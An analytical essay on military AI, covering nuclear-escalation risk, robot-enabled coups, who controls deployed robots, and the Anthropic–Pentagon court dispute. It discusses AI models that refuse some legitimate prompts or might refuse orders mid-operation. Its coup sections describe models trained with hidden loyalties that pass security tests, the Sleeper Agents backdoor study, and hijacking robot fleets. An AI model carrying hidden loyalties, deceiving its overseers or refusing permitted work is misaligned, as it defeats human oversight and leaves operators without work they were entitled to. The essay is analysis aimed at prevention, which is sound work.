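Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, argues in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* that campaigners against killer robots concentrate on humanitarian questions and neglect the risk that military AI could contribute to a war between great powers. Faster decisions, automation bias and accidents in complicated systems could each make such a war more likely, and a nuclear war could kill billions. The charity therefore advises donors to fund research on these risks and confidence-building measures between the main military powers, rather than a campaign for a binding ban.

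An attack by Aguirre's 200,000 drones would kill 100,000 people if everything worked, so even a small rise in the chance of nuclear war could kill more people on average. Maas and colleagues also rate the combination of military AI and nuclear weapons as the greater danger. But a ranking by expected deaths depends on how much military AI raises the chance of nuclear war, which nobody has measured. Deaths from badly controlled drones would also matter in wars that never come close to nuclear use.

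Others consider the nuclear fear exaggerated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that the more confident governments are that they could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less reason they have to take dangerous risks with AI.

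Much of the nuclear danger also has little to do with robots, so Founders Pledge includes early-warning and decision-support software in its analysis. Its argument, like the AI Now Institute's, is a stronger case for paying more attention to military AI as a whole than for treating armed robots as a separate category.

### Could precise machines save lives?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that they could make war less deadly. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, whereas an army can program a robot to hold its fire, because losing the robot costs only money. Robots also don't kill out of revenge. Aguirre concedes that autonomous weapons could be far more selective than nuclear bombs and thinks it would be relatively easy to stop them from targeting children or the wounded. That seems optimistic, because classifiers can fail badly in unfamiliar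 conditions.

The evidence of benefit is strongest for soldiers. Ukraine's ground robots already spare them many dangerous supply and evacuation trips. But operators usually steer these robots remotely, so the benefit comes from keeping people at a distance rather than from letting software choose targets.

The record of piloted drones is discouraging for civilians. United Nations human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots had live video and could often see whom they were attacking. Precision protects civilians only if the people giving the orders want to spare them, and an autonomous drone would carry out a criminal order at least as precisely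 as a lawful one. It is unknown whether such drones would make fewer mistakes than soldiers, because no army has published the error rates needed to compare them.

Even if autonomous weapons saved lives in ordinary wars, a higher risk of nuclear war could cancel the benefit. Aguirre cites estimates of 0.5 to 20 percent for the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades and puts the deaths in its first year at 1 to 7 billion. The forum commenter replies that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, so weapons that prevented a quarter of these deaths would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years.

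Let *p* be the chance of nuclear war without autonomous weapons, *N* the number of people it would kill, and *r* the proportion by which the weapons raise that chance. The weapons cause more deaths than they prevent if *r* × *p* × *N* is greater than 650,000. With Aguirre's lowest figures, *p* × *N* is 5 million, so the weapons would have to raise the chance by more than 13 percent, for example from 0.5 to 0.57 percent. With his highest figures, *p* × *N* is 1.4 billion, and an increase of about 0.05 percent, from 20 to 20.01 percent, would be enough.

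Aguirre assumes an increase of 10 percent, which the commenter considers too pessimistic. Even under that assumption, the weapons would save more lives than they take at the lowest figures, but at the highest they would take about 140 million lives. Wargames and accident records are not yet enough to determine which of these figures is more accurate.

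## Could robots let a few people seize power?

Autonomous weapons could also change who rules the country that owns them. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to surround parliament, police to arrest the opposition, and workers to keep the electricity on afterwards. Any of these people can refuse. Robots that obeyed every order could do these jobs, so whoever commanded enough of them could take or keep power with very few supporters.

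The argument has three premises: rulers depend on people who can refuse orders, robots could replace those people and would not refuse, and a small group could gain command of enough robots.

### The power to refuse

The first premise has good historical support. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops did not remove them, and the lawmakers voted against martial law, which ended after about six hours.

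Refusal often fails, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and they went in under other officers. In 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse his men from a massacre of Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 immediately accepted.

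Anyone planning a coup has to recruit officers without knowing who will refuse, and each of them might report the plan. Rulers have long tried to reduce this risk by filling their guards with relatives or foreign mercenaries. With a robot guard, there would be far fewer people to recruit.

The second premise applies only to robots that act without operators. If every armed drone needs its own pilot, an army with 10,000 drones in the air depends on 10,000 people who can refuse orders. If each operator supervises forty drones, the number falls to 250. If no human is in the loop, it might fall to one commander and some technicians. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore a safeguard against a seizure of power as well as against mistaken targets.

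The third premise is the hardest to judge, because it depends on how an army divides command and on how many robots a coup would take.

### The 2013 LessWrong debate

*Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, contains an early version of the argument. The discussion began with a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez, who warned that robots able to kill without a human decision would let a few people gather enormous power. The opening post added that a tyrant has to convince human soldiers, who may mutiny, but would not have to convince drones.

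One participant replied that soldiers also commit atrocities nobody ordered. A drone won't torture a prisoner out of boredom, and an army can record every order. This is a good argument about conduct in war but a weaker one about coups, because a record of orders is little use once the person who gave them controls the courts. Another participant pointed out that soldiers find it harder to see their own countrymen as the enemy, so they may be more likely to refuse orders in a coup than in a foreign war.

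Others doubted that robots would add much to the danger. One participant guessed that robots might raise the chance of such a takeover from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, which would still make it less likely than other disasters. Even so, this would triple the risk of something that might be very hard to reverse. Another argued that a president with a small group of accomplices could seize power more easily with nuclear weapons. But a nuclear bomb can only destroy a city, whereas robots could guard its roads and checkpoints and arrest particular people.

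Suarez wanted a legal ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, objected that under a ban "only rogue nations will have massive drone armies". Another difficulty raised in the replies was that a government could build ordinary piloted drones and make them autonomous at the last minute by changing their software.

#### How many robots would it take?

Much of the dispute was about scale. The original poster imagined an army large enough to subdue the whole American population and asked how long the government would need to build 100 million killer robots. A critic answered that it never would, because maintenance alone, at $6,000 per robot, would cost $600 billion, roughly the entire American military budget at the time. The critic thought the true cost was about 1,000 times higher.

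If the 6,000 dollars is a yearly cost, such an army looks less absurd today than it did in 2013, but it would still be extravagant. SIPRI estimated American military spending at 997 billion dollars in 2024, so the army's 600 billion would be about 60 percent of that.

A coup would need far fewer robots. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the AI research group Forethought, notes that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so 10,000 robots would be a high estimate of the number needed if each could replace one soldier.

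Forethought also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about 18 dollars an hour to own and run, and mass production could reduce that cost to less than one dollar. At one dollar an hour, a robot working day and night would cost 8,760 dollars a year, close to the figure in the LessWrong thread.

| Yearly cost of one robot | 100 million robots | 10,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| $6,000 (the critic's first figure) | $600 billion | $60 million |
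| $8,760 ($1 an hour, day and night) | $876 billion | $88 million |
| $100,000 (planned lease of a Phantom) | $10 trillion | $1 billion |
| $6 million (the critic's higher estimate) | $600 trillion | $60 billion |

Even at the highest price, 10,000 robots would cost only about 6 percent of what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2024. A head of state might not have to pay extra, because the army would already have bought the robots to fight foreign enemies. Cost is therefore a good reason to doubt that robots could occupy every street in America, but not that they could seize the capital.

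Ten thousand robots could not defeat the 1.3 million Americans on active military duty if those troops fought back. The plotters would have to persuade those troops that the coup had already succeeded, or stop them from reacting in time. The number of robots needed depends mostly on how many other forces stay out of the fight.

The opening post also argued that a robot army would remain dangerous even if a trustworthy president built it, because successors would inherit it. The post assumed that each presidential election has a 5 percent chance of producing someone who would abuse the army, and added up these chances over about fifty years to get 62.5 percent. Probabilities can't be added this way, and the correct figure is about 47 percent. The 5 percent is a guess, but even at 1 percent per election, the risk over fifty years would be about 12 percent.

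### Three ways to command a robot army

Forethought's report assumes AI systems far more capable than today's, which can outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. It considers the people most likely to attempt a coup with these systems to be heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of companies or government projects that develop the most advanced AI. The report describes three risk factors, each of which could give a different kind of plotter control of military robots.

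#### Loyalty to an institution's leader

An army might openly build robots that obey one person. Forethought imagines a country that rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival is threatening it. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but don't specify which takes priority if the two conflict. As a result, the robots sometimes obey him even when his orders are illegal and help him stage a coup.

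A president could use military robots in a coup even if he hadn't planned one when the army bought them. Heads of state have legitimate reasons to want an army that obeys them, and it is hard to specify exactly when a robot should refuse. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the president and the supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side.

Forethought considers the danger of a few people using robots to seize power real even if researchers learn to make AI do exactly what its developers intend. A robot that always followed orders would be more useful to a dictator than one that sometimes ignored them.

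#### Hidden loyalty

An AI system could also appear to serve the army while secretly serving someone else. Forethought worries most about the head of a leading AI company. Once AI systems have replaced most of the company's engineers, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually into the software the army buys for its robots. The robots would pass the army's security tests and appear loyal to the army until he gave them an order.

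In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of such hidden behaviour. They trained language models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, but the researchers had planted it themselves and knew what to look for. Forethought acknowledges that giving a prominent AI system a hidden loyalty would be very difficult today, partly because it would take a lot of technical work that colleagues might notice.

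Inspectors can sometimes find a hidden goal. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have one and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only interact with the model, failed. An army that buys robot software without seeing how the developer trained it would be in the fourth team's position.

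#### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A small group with much better AI than everyone else could also use it to hack military robots that other people command, disabling some and taking over the rest. If the same AI company had helped design most of these robots, they might share a weakness, and finding it could let the group hack much of the fleet by deliberately causing a common-mode failure.

The group could also build its own robots. Raising a private army currently takes years and many people, any of whom might reveal the plan. Forethought fears that advanced AI could design the weapons and run the factories with hardly any human workers. This way of staging a coup doesn't require the state to have deployed military AI first, unlike the other three in the report: an openly loyal robot army, a secretly loyal one, and hacking.

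The three risk factors can also reinforce one another. A company head with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties in systems the company then sells to the army, and nobody else would have the tools to detect them.

Between 1950 and 2010, more than 200 coups succeeded, but they have been rare in established democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect others to do the same. Forethought's argument therefore matters for countries that have little to fear from their generals today. Its weakness is that AI would have to become much more capable, armies would have to hand over much of their fighting to it, and existing safeguards would have to fail, all of which are uncertain. Forethought sensibly gives no overall probability, since there is little evidence about any of these steps.

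After a coup, robots could also make the new regime harder to remove. Strikes put little pressure on a ruler if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and he could eventually use machines to replace even the allies who helped him take power.

### How Forethought would prevent a coup

Forethought's countermeasures are rules about what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways of giving more people the power to intervene.

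#### Dividing command

The most important rule for military robots is that no single person should command enough of them to stage a coup. Forethought suggests two ways to arrange this. Junior officers could each control a small group of robots, so a general would need their cooperation to use a large force. Or orders to a large group could require approval from several people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones.

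The first option preserves something close to today's chain of command, but only while the officers have a real choice. The second could take away the speed that makes armies want autonomous weapons. Forethought would require approval from more people for larger changes in strategic objectives. This suggests a compromise in which one officer could approve a routine patrol, but sending 5,000 robots into the capital would need many signatures.

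The report also suggests, more tentatively, forbidding fully autonomous weapons from attacking a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers could put down a domestic revolt, so people could still refuse orders where refusal matters most. But a government could label its opponents foreign agents, and the robots would need a reliable way to tell which country they were in even when satellite positioning signals were faked.

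#### Robots that refuse

Forethought also wants military AI to follow the law and refuse orders to break it. This would replace the soldier's conscience with something like a programmed one. Today's military AI leaves legal judgments to its operators, and many officers would hate a weapon that could refuse their orders during a battle.

Making robots obey the law would also give power to whoever decides what the law means. If robots followed the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people could hide their real intentions. If they obeyed a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they interpreted the text themselves, a clever lawyer might find a loophole. Forethought does not claim to have solved this problem, but it recommends testing the rules on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone deploys the robots.

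#### Suppliers, switches and audits

Forethought recommends that armies buy robots from several suppliers so that one company's hidden loyalties could not affect the whole force. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, because having several suppliers provides little protection if the same model helped write all their software.

Autonomous weapons should also have a remote off-switch that works independently of their AI, in case the AI itself goes wrong. But anyone who controlled the off-switches could disable the robots defending the government and then attack it with other robots. Armies would therefore have to divide control of the switches as carefully as command of the weapons.

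The report recommends that AI developers have independent auditors check their models for hidden loyalties, with access to training data and code. Developers should also log what employees ask their AI systems to do, and several people should check every change to the training code. Storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places would make later tampering detectable. These measures have to work even against the company's chief executive, who can normally demand an exception.

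Forethought also advises against merging the leading AI projects into a single government programme unless necessary to reduce other risks. Outsiders would struggle to check the programme's systems, and every branch of the armed forces might depend on them. However, a single programme could have stronger security and face less pressure to rush.

A president or company head could try to remove all these protections. Forethought replies that one person acting alone could not remove some of them, such as contract terms that bind both a government and its supplier. It also expects many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came up. This second point seems persuasive, since even a lock that an expert can open prevents many thefts. But protections that can be removed would not stop a determined leader who had years to prepare.

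### Companies with robot workforces

In October 2025 Elon Musk asked Tesla's investors to approve a pay plan worth up to a trillion dollars. He said he worried that if he built an "enormous robot army" of Tesla's Optimus humanoids, somebody might later oust him. Electrek (2025), which described Optimus as often remote-controlled, reported that he wanted a strong influence over the robots but not control. In Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), he added that he should not have so many votes that "I can't be fired if I go insane".

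Futurism reported that the plan's targets included a million humanoid robots and that Musk was seeking to increase his stake in Tesla from 13 to 25 percent. Shareholders approved the plan in November 2025.

A million Optimus robots would be nearly as numerous as America's active-duty troops, so it matters who could give all of them an order at once. They would still equal less than one percent of the American workforce, and "army" was probably a figure of speech, since Optimus is supposed to work in factories and homes.

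A company's shareholders may not be able to control its robots. They can vote to replace the board, and the board can fire the chief executive. But if he refuses to leave, somebody has to cancel his passwords and lock him out of the system that updates the robots. In an ordinary company, engineers would do this, so the refusal argument applies to them as well as to soldiers. If AI systems loyal to the chief executive had replaced the engineers, the board's decision might have no effect.

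Employees have restrained companies before. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew its contract. A company that needed very few workers could ignore such a protest.

A company with a very large robot workforce could also gain power without attacking anybody. If its robots ran a country's ports or harvested most of its food, the company could threaten to stop work unless the government dropped a law the company opposed. Trade unions have long used strikes in a similar way, but a union leader has to persuade members to stop working, while the head of a robot company would not have to persuade the robots.

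#### Robots that build robots

No company is close to this position. Tesla would need a much larger fleet, and its robots would have to be able to do a much wider range of jobs. But the danger would grow quickly if robots could build more robots. A company that started with a million robots and doubled that number every year would have 128 million after seven years. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a separate Forethought essay by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, argues that AI and robots could accelerate industrial growth in this way.

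Forethought's coup report describes an extreme scenario in which a company automates its own research, replaces its employees, and builds a vast network of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, its chief executive orders the robots to make tiny armed drones and attack military and political leaders. Forethought therefore wants governments to oversee factories based on what they could produce, since a factory that makes delivery drones might need only small changes to make weapons.

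This scenario gives governments a reason to treat military and corporate robots together, because a government might control every weapon in its army and still overlook a company that could quickly build weapons of its own.

#### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares some of these fears. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). AI would control each drone, and a more powerful AI would coordinate them across the world.

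A dictator could use such a swarm, but Amodei also worries about democracies. According to The Decoder, he fears that too few people might have their "fingers on the button" of a drone army. He lists autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance, personalized propaganda and strategic advice from AI as four tools that autocracies could use to oppress their citizens. In March 2026, he warned that a single leader might control an army of 10 million drones, Business Today (2026) reported.

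Amodei thinks democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic enemies, and he does not propose that they give up autonomous weapons. This line is difficult to draw because the same swarm of weapons that deters a foreign dictator could help a president seize power at home.

Amodei also counts AI companies themselves as "the next tier of risk", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He heads one of these companies and has an interest in presenting it as responsible, but his warning also applies to him. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he is uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power has become concentrated in his industry.

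### What could stop a robot coup?

#### Maintenance crews

Robots need people to charge their batteries, replace broken parts and load their weapons. One participant in the LessWrong thread pointed out that the Predator, a large American drone, needed more support staff than a fighter jet. Keeping one in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, while an F-16 needed fewer than 100 per mission. Another replied that the drone stayed up much longer, so it needed only about 7 people per hour of flight, compared with up to 25 for an F-16 on a four-hour mission. Even so, keeping ten Predators in the air would take about 1,700 people, any of whom might refuse.

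According to the opening post, a tyrant could use the first drones to threaten the crews who maintain the others. A critic asked why this would work better with drones than with rifles, and nobody had a very good answer. If the crews refuse to work, their drones soon stop flying.

If maintenance crews went on strike, the robots might not stop working soon enough to prevent a coup. South Korea's martial law lasted six hours, and robots with full batteries might need no maintenance in that time. A strike would therefore protect better against a long dictatorship than against the coup itself, and it would no longer protect anyone once robots could maintain one another.

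#### Supply chains

Suppliers and foreign governments can refuse to sell motors, batteries or chips. Musk told investors that humanoid robots have no existing supply chain, so Tesla will have to make many of the parts itself. These constraints make a secret private robot army very difficult to build today, but they hinder a head of state less if the country's army already has its robots.

If Tesla succeeds in making its own parts, fewer suppliers will be able to refuse to supply it. To be completely independent, it would also need to control mines, power plants and chip factories. Supply chains therefore limit a company's power as long as people outside the company run, or foreign governments control, some essential part of production.

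#### The law

Coups are illegal almost everywhere, but courts rely on police and soldiers to enforce their decisions. If a ruler's robots have replaced those people, courts cannot enforce their orders unless the robots are also built to obey the courts.

The law can do more before a coup than once one has begun. Legislators can require several robot suppliers, divided command, and inspections of what a company's factories can make. These measures depend on officials willing to enforce them, so they have to be in place before robots replace those officials.

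#### Rival forces

Other armed forces are a stronger obstacle because they could resist even if robots no longer depended on people. An army might divide its robots among commanders who distrust one another, and a plotter who controlled one group would have to fight the rest. For this reason, many rulers already keep a separate guard to balance the regular army.

This protection fails if the groups share a hidden weakness. A plotter who could hack all of them, or to whom all their software was secretly loyal, would face no rivals. Divided command also makes it more likely that two robot forces from the same country will fight each other, in a power struggle or because one mistakes the other for an enemy.

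## Who controls a robot once it is deployed?

An army can divide command of its robots only if it knows everyone who can direct, change or stop them. Besides its own officers, that may include the company that trained the AI model, the company that built the robot's body, the government and a competent hacker. Businesses that buy robots have the same problem.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them after deployment |
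|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model, teach it to refuse tasks, release new versions | Can't change a copy that runs on somebody else's computers |
| Manufacturer | Update software, collect data, sometimes lock the machine | Needs a connection to the robot |
| Owner | Choose the job, add equipment, switch the robot off | Often depends on the manufacturer for repairs and updates |
| Operator or commander | Give orders, approve or stop actions | Time, training and the radio link |
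| State | License, ban, seize, or compel a company to supply | Has little power over foreign armies and companies |
| Intruder | Whatever the hacked account or connection allows | Security measures, and the risk of discovery |

### From the developer to the intruder

Developers exercise most of their control before deployment, by training a model to do some things and refuse others. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

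A developer's control over a deployed robot depends on where the model runs. A warehouse robot may get its instructions from a model on the developer's servers, but a drone that has to fly through jamming must carry its model on board, where the developer can't reach it.

Owners decide how a robot is used, and they may use it in ways its maker never intended. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached about half a kilogram of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, which was built to keep people away from explosions. They steered it towards a gunman who had shot five officers dead, and detonated the explosive, killing him.

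Operators and commanders control the robot moment to moment, but formal authority helps them little if they misunderstand what the machine will do. In 2003, an officer with authority over Patriot launchers ordered them to "ready" without meaning to fire, and the system launched a missile.

A state can stop an entire fleet without changing its software. About three weeks after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Two days later, Cruise stopped running them in the rest of the country.

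Intruders can take control of a deployed robot without any authority over it. In 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, drove them around people's homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. Larger robots could have done more physical harm.

### The manufacturer's connection

Many manufacturers keep a connection to the machines they sell so they can find faults and update the software. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested two electric buses inside a mine to avoid interference from outside signals. It found that Yutong, the Chinese maker of one of them, could reach the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network and, in theory, stop the bus. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, had no remote update function. Both buses have human drivers, whereas a robot has none, but even a driver can do little if the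 manufacturer cuts the power.

A remote lock can also be useful. CNN reported that in 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya. The thieves couldn't use the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. An army might want to be able to lock its own robots if they were captured, provided the manufacturer couldn't lock them too.

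Owners may not know that their robot can be accessed remotely. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported in 2025 that the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, came with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone who obtained the right key could find online robots and log in to any that still used the default password. Later that year, they published a Bluetooth flaw in newer Unitree models, including humanoids. A robot infected through this flaw could infect others within range, so an intruder who reached one robot in a warehouse might be able to take over the rest.

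Governments have responded mainly by restricting machines from rival countries. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian software in connected cars starting with model year 2027, and certain hardware starting with model year 2030. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, but Americans could keep flying drones they already owned. China has kept Teslas away from some military sites since 2021 because the cars have cameras.

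These restrictions make sense as protection against Beijing or Washington ordering a manufacturer to misuse its access. They do little to prevent misuse by a domestic manufacturer with the same access, or by a hacker who steals the manufacturer's keys. A rule that let owners see and close every remote connection would cover all of these cases, though owners who closed those connections would have to install safety updates by hand.

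### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best public record of a dispute over control concerns an AI model rather than a robot. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court after the company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for every lawful purpose. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit noted that someone could deploy Claude to identify a target and launch a strike by itself. Neither that opinion nor the California court's account of the facts describes the armed forces using Claude this way.

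American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already relaxed its usage policy for the Pentagon, allowing it to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

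In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department demanded a new contract that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

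Amodei defended the exception for autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for them and that a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the company's terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, unless it agreed to all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened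 to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even if it was unrelated to the armed forces, but he expected Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

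#### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could control a model after delivering it. Once the company hands over a finished model, it can't alter the model, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The deployed copy doesn't change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its ban on autonomous warfare, and it might never have known if the department had broken the contract.

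Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions. He later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. No commander would want to make that call during a missile attack. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the restrictions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Both descriptions can be true, because a ban on a category of use becomes an operational question when a commander wants an exception.

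In the department's other example, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation when speaking to a contractor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. But the D.C. Circuit thought the episode had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

#### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic, but she accepted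 that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers.

The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

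The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). But on 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Henderson dissented.

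Much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The law in the Washington case refers to "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report.

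Henderson replied that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says she feared the government could otherwise label any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction that the government dislikes. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

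According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government no longer claimed in Washington that Anthropic could alter a deployed model. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. This reasoning is partly convincing, since a tendency to refuse certain tasks might survive the department's tests and appear only in combat, but the same could happen with any other developer's model.

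The two courts can both be right about the statutes, but they contradict each other on the Constitution. Lin concluded that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the reason was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. They also disagreed about whether the company was entitled to a hearing before the designation or only afterwards.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,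 expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are too few to support a confident prediction. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

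The decision could also affect companies that make robots. National Law Review warns that, on the majority's reading, a supplier could count as a risk merely because it can send out software updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Many robot manufacturers can do both. If they gave up remote access to keep their military contracts, it would be harder for them to interfere with an army's robots, but also harder to repair a dangerous fault in all of them at once.

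#### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A supplier knows little about a classified operation, and soldiers may die if their software refuses an order halfway through. Judge Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted models could shut down and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

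Anthropic replies that it knows how its model fails. In an email to Michael in January 2026, Amodei said his proposals came from understanding the model's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he wasn't questioning the department's military expertise. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer sets a jet's maximum speed because its engineers know when the wings will break, even though the pilot may know more about the battle.

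That comparison supports the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Claude's reliability is a technical question that the department could settle by testing, and Anthropic might have to lift the weapons restriction if the model improved. Mass surveillance is mostly a question of what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens, on which Anthropic has less special knowledge. Amodei's point that the law lags behind the technology is serious, but it is mainly a reason for Congress to change the law.

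A supplier that rejects the government's terms can withdraw, as Amodei offered to do, and the government can buy elsewhere. That outcome would have respected both arguments. The dispute became much more serious when Hegseth tried to punish the company as well as replace it, because other suppliers might then hesitate to report that their models are unsafe for a particular job.

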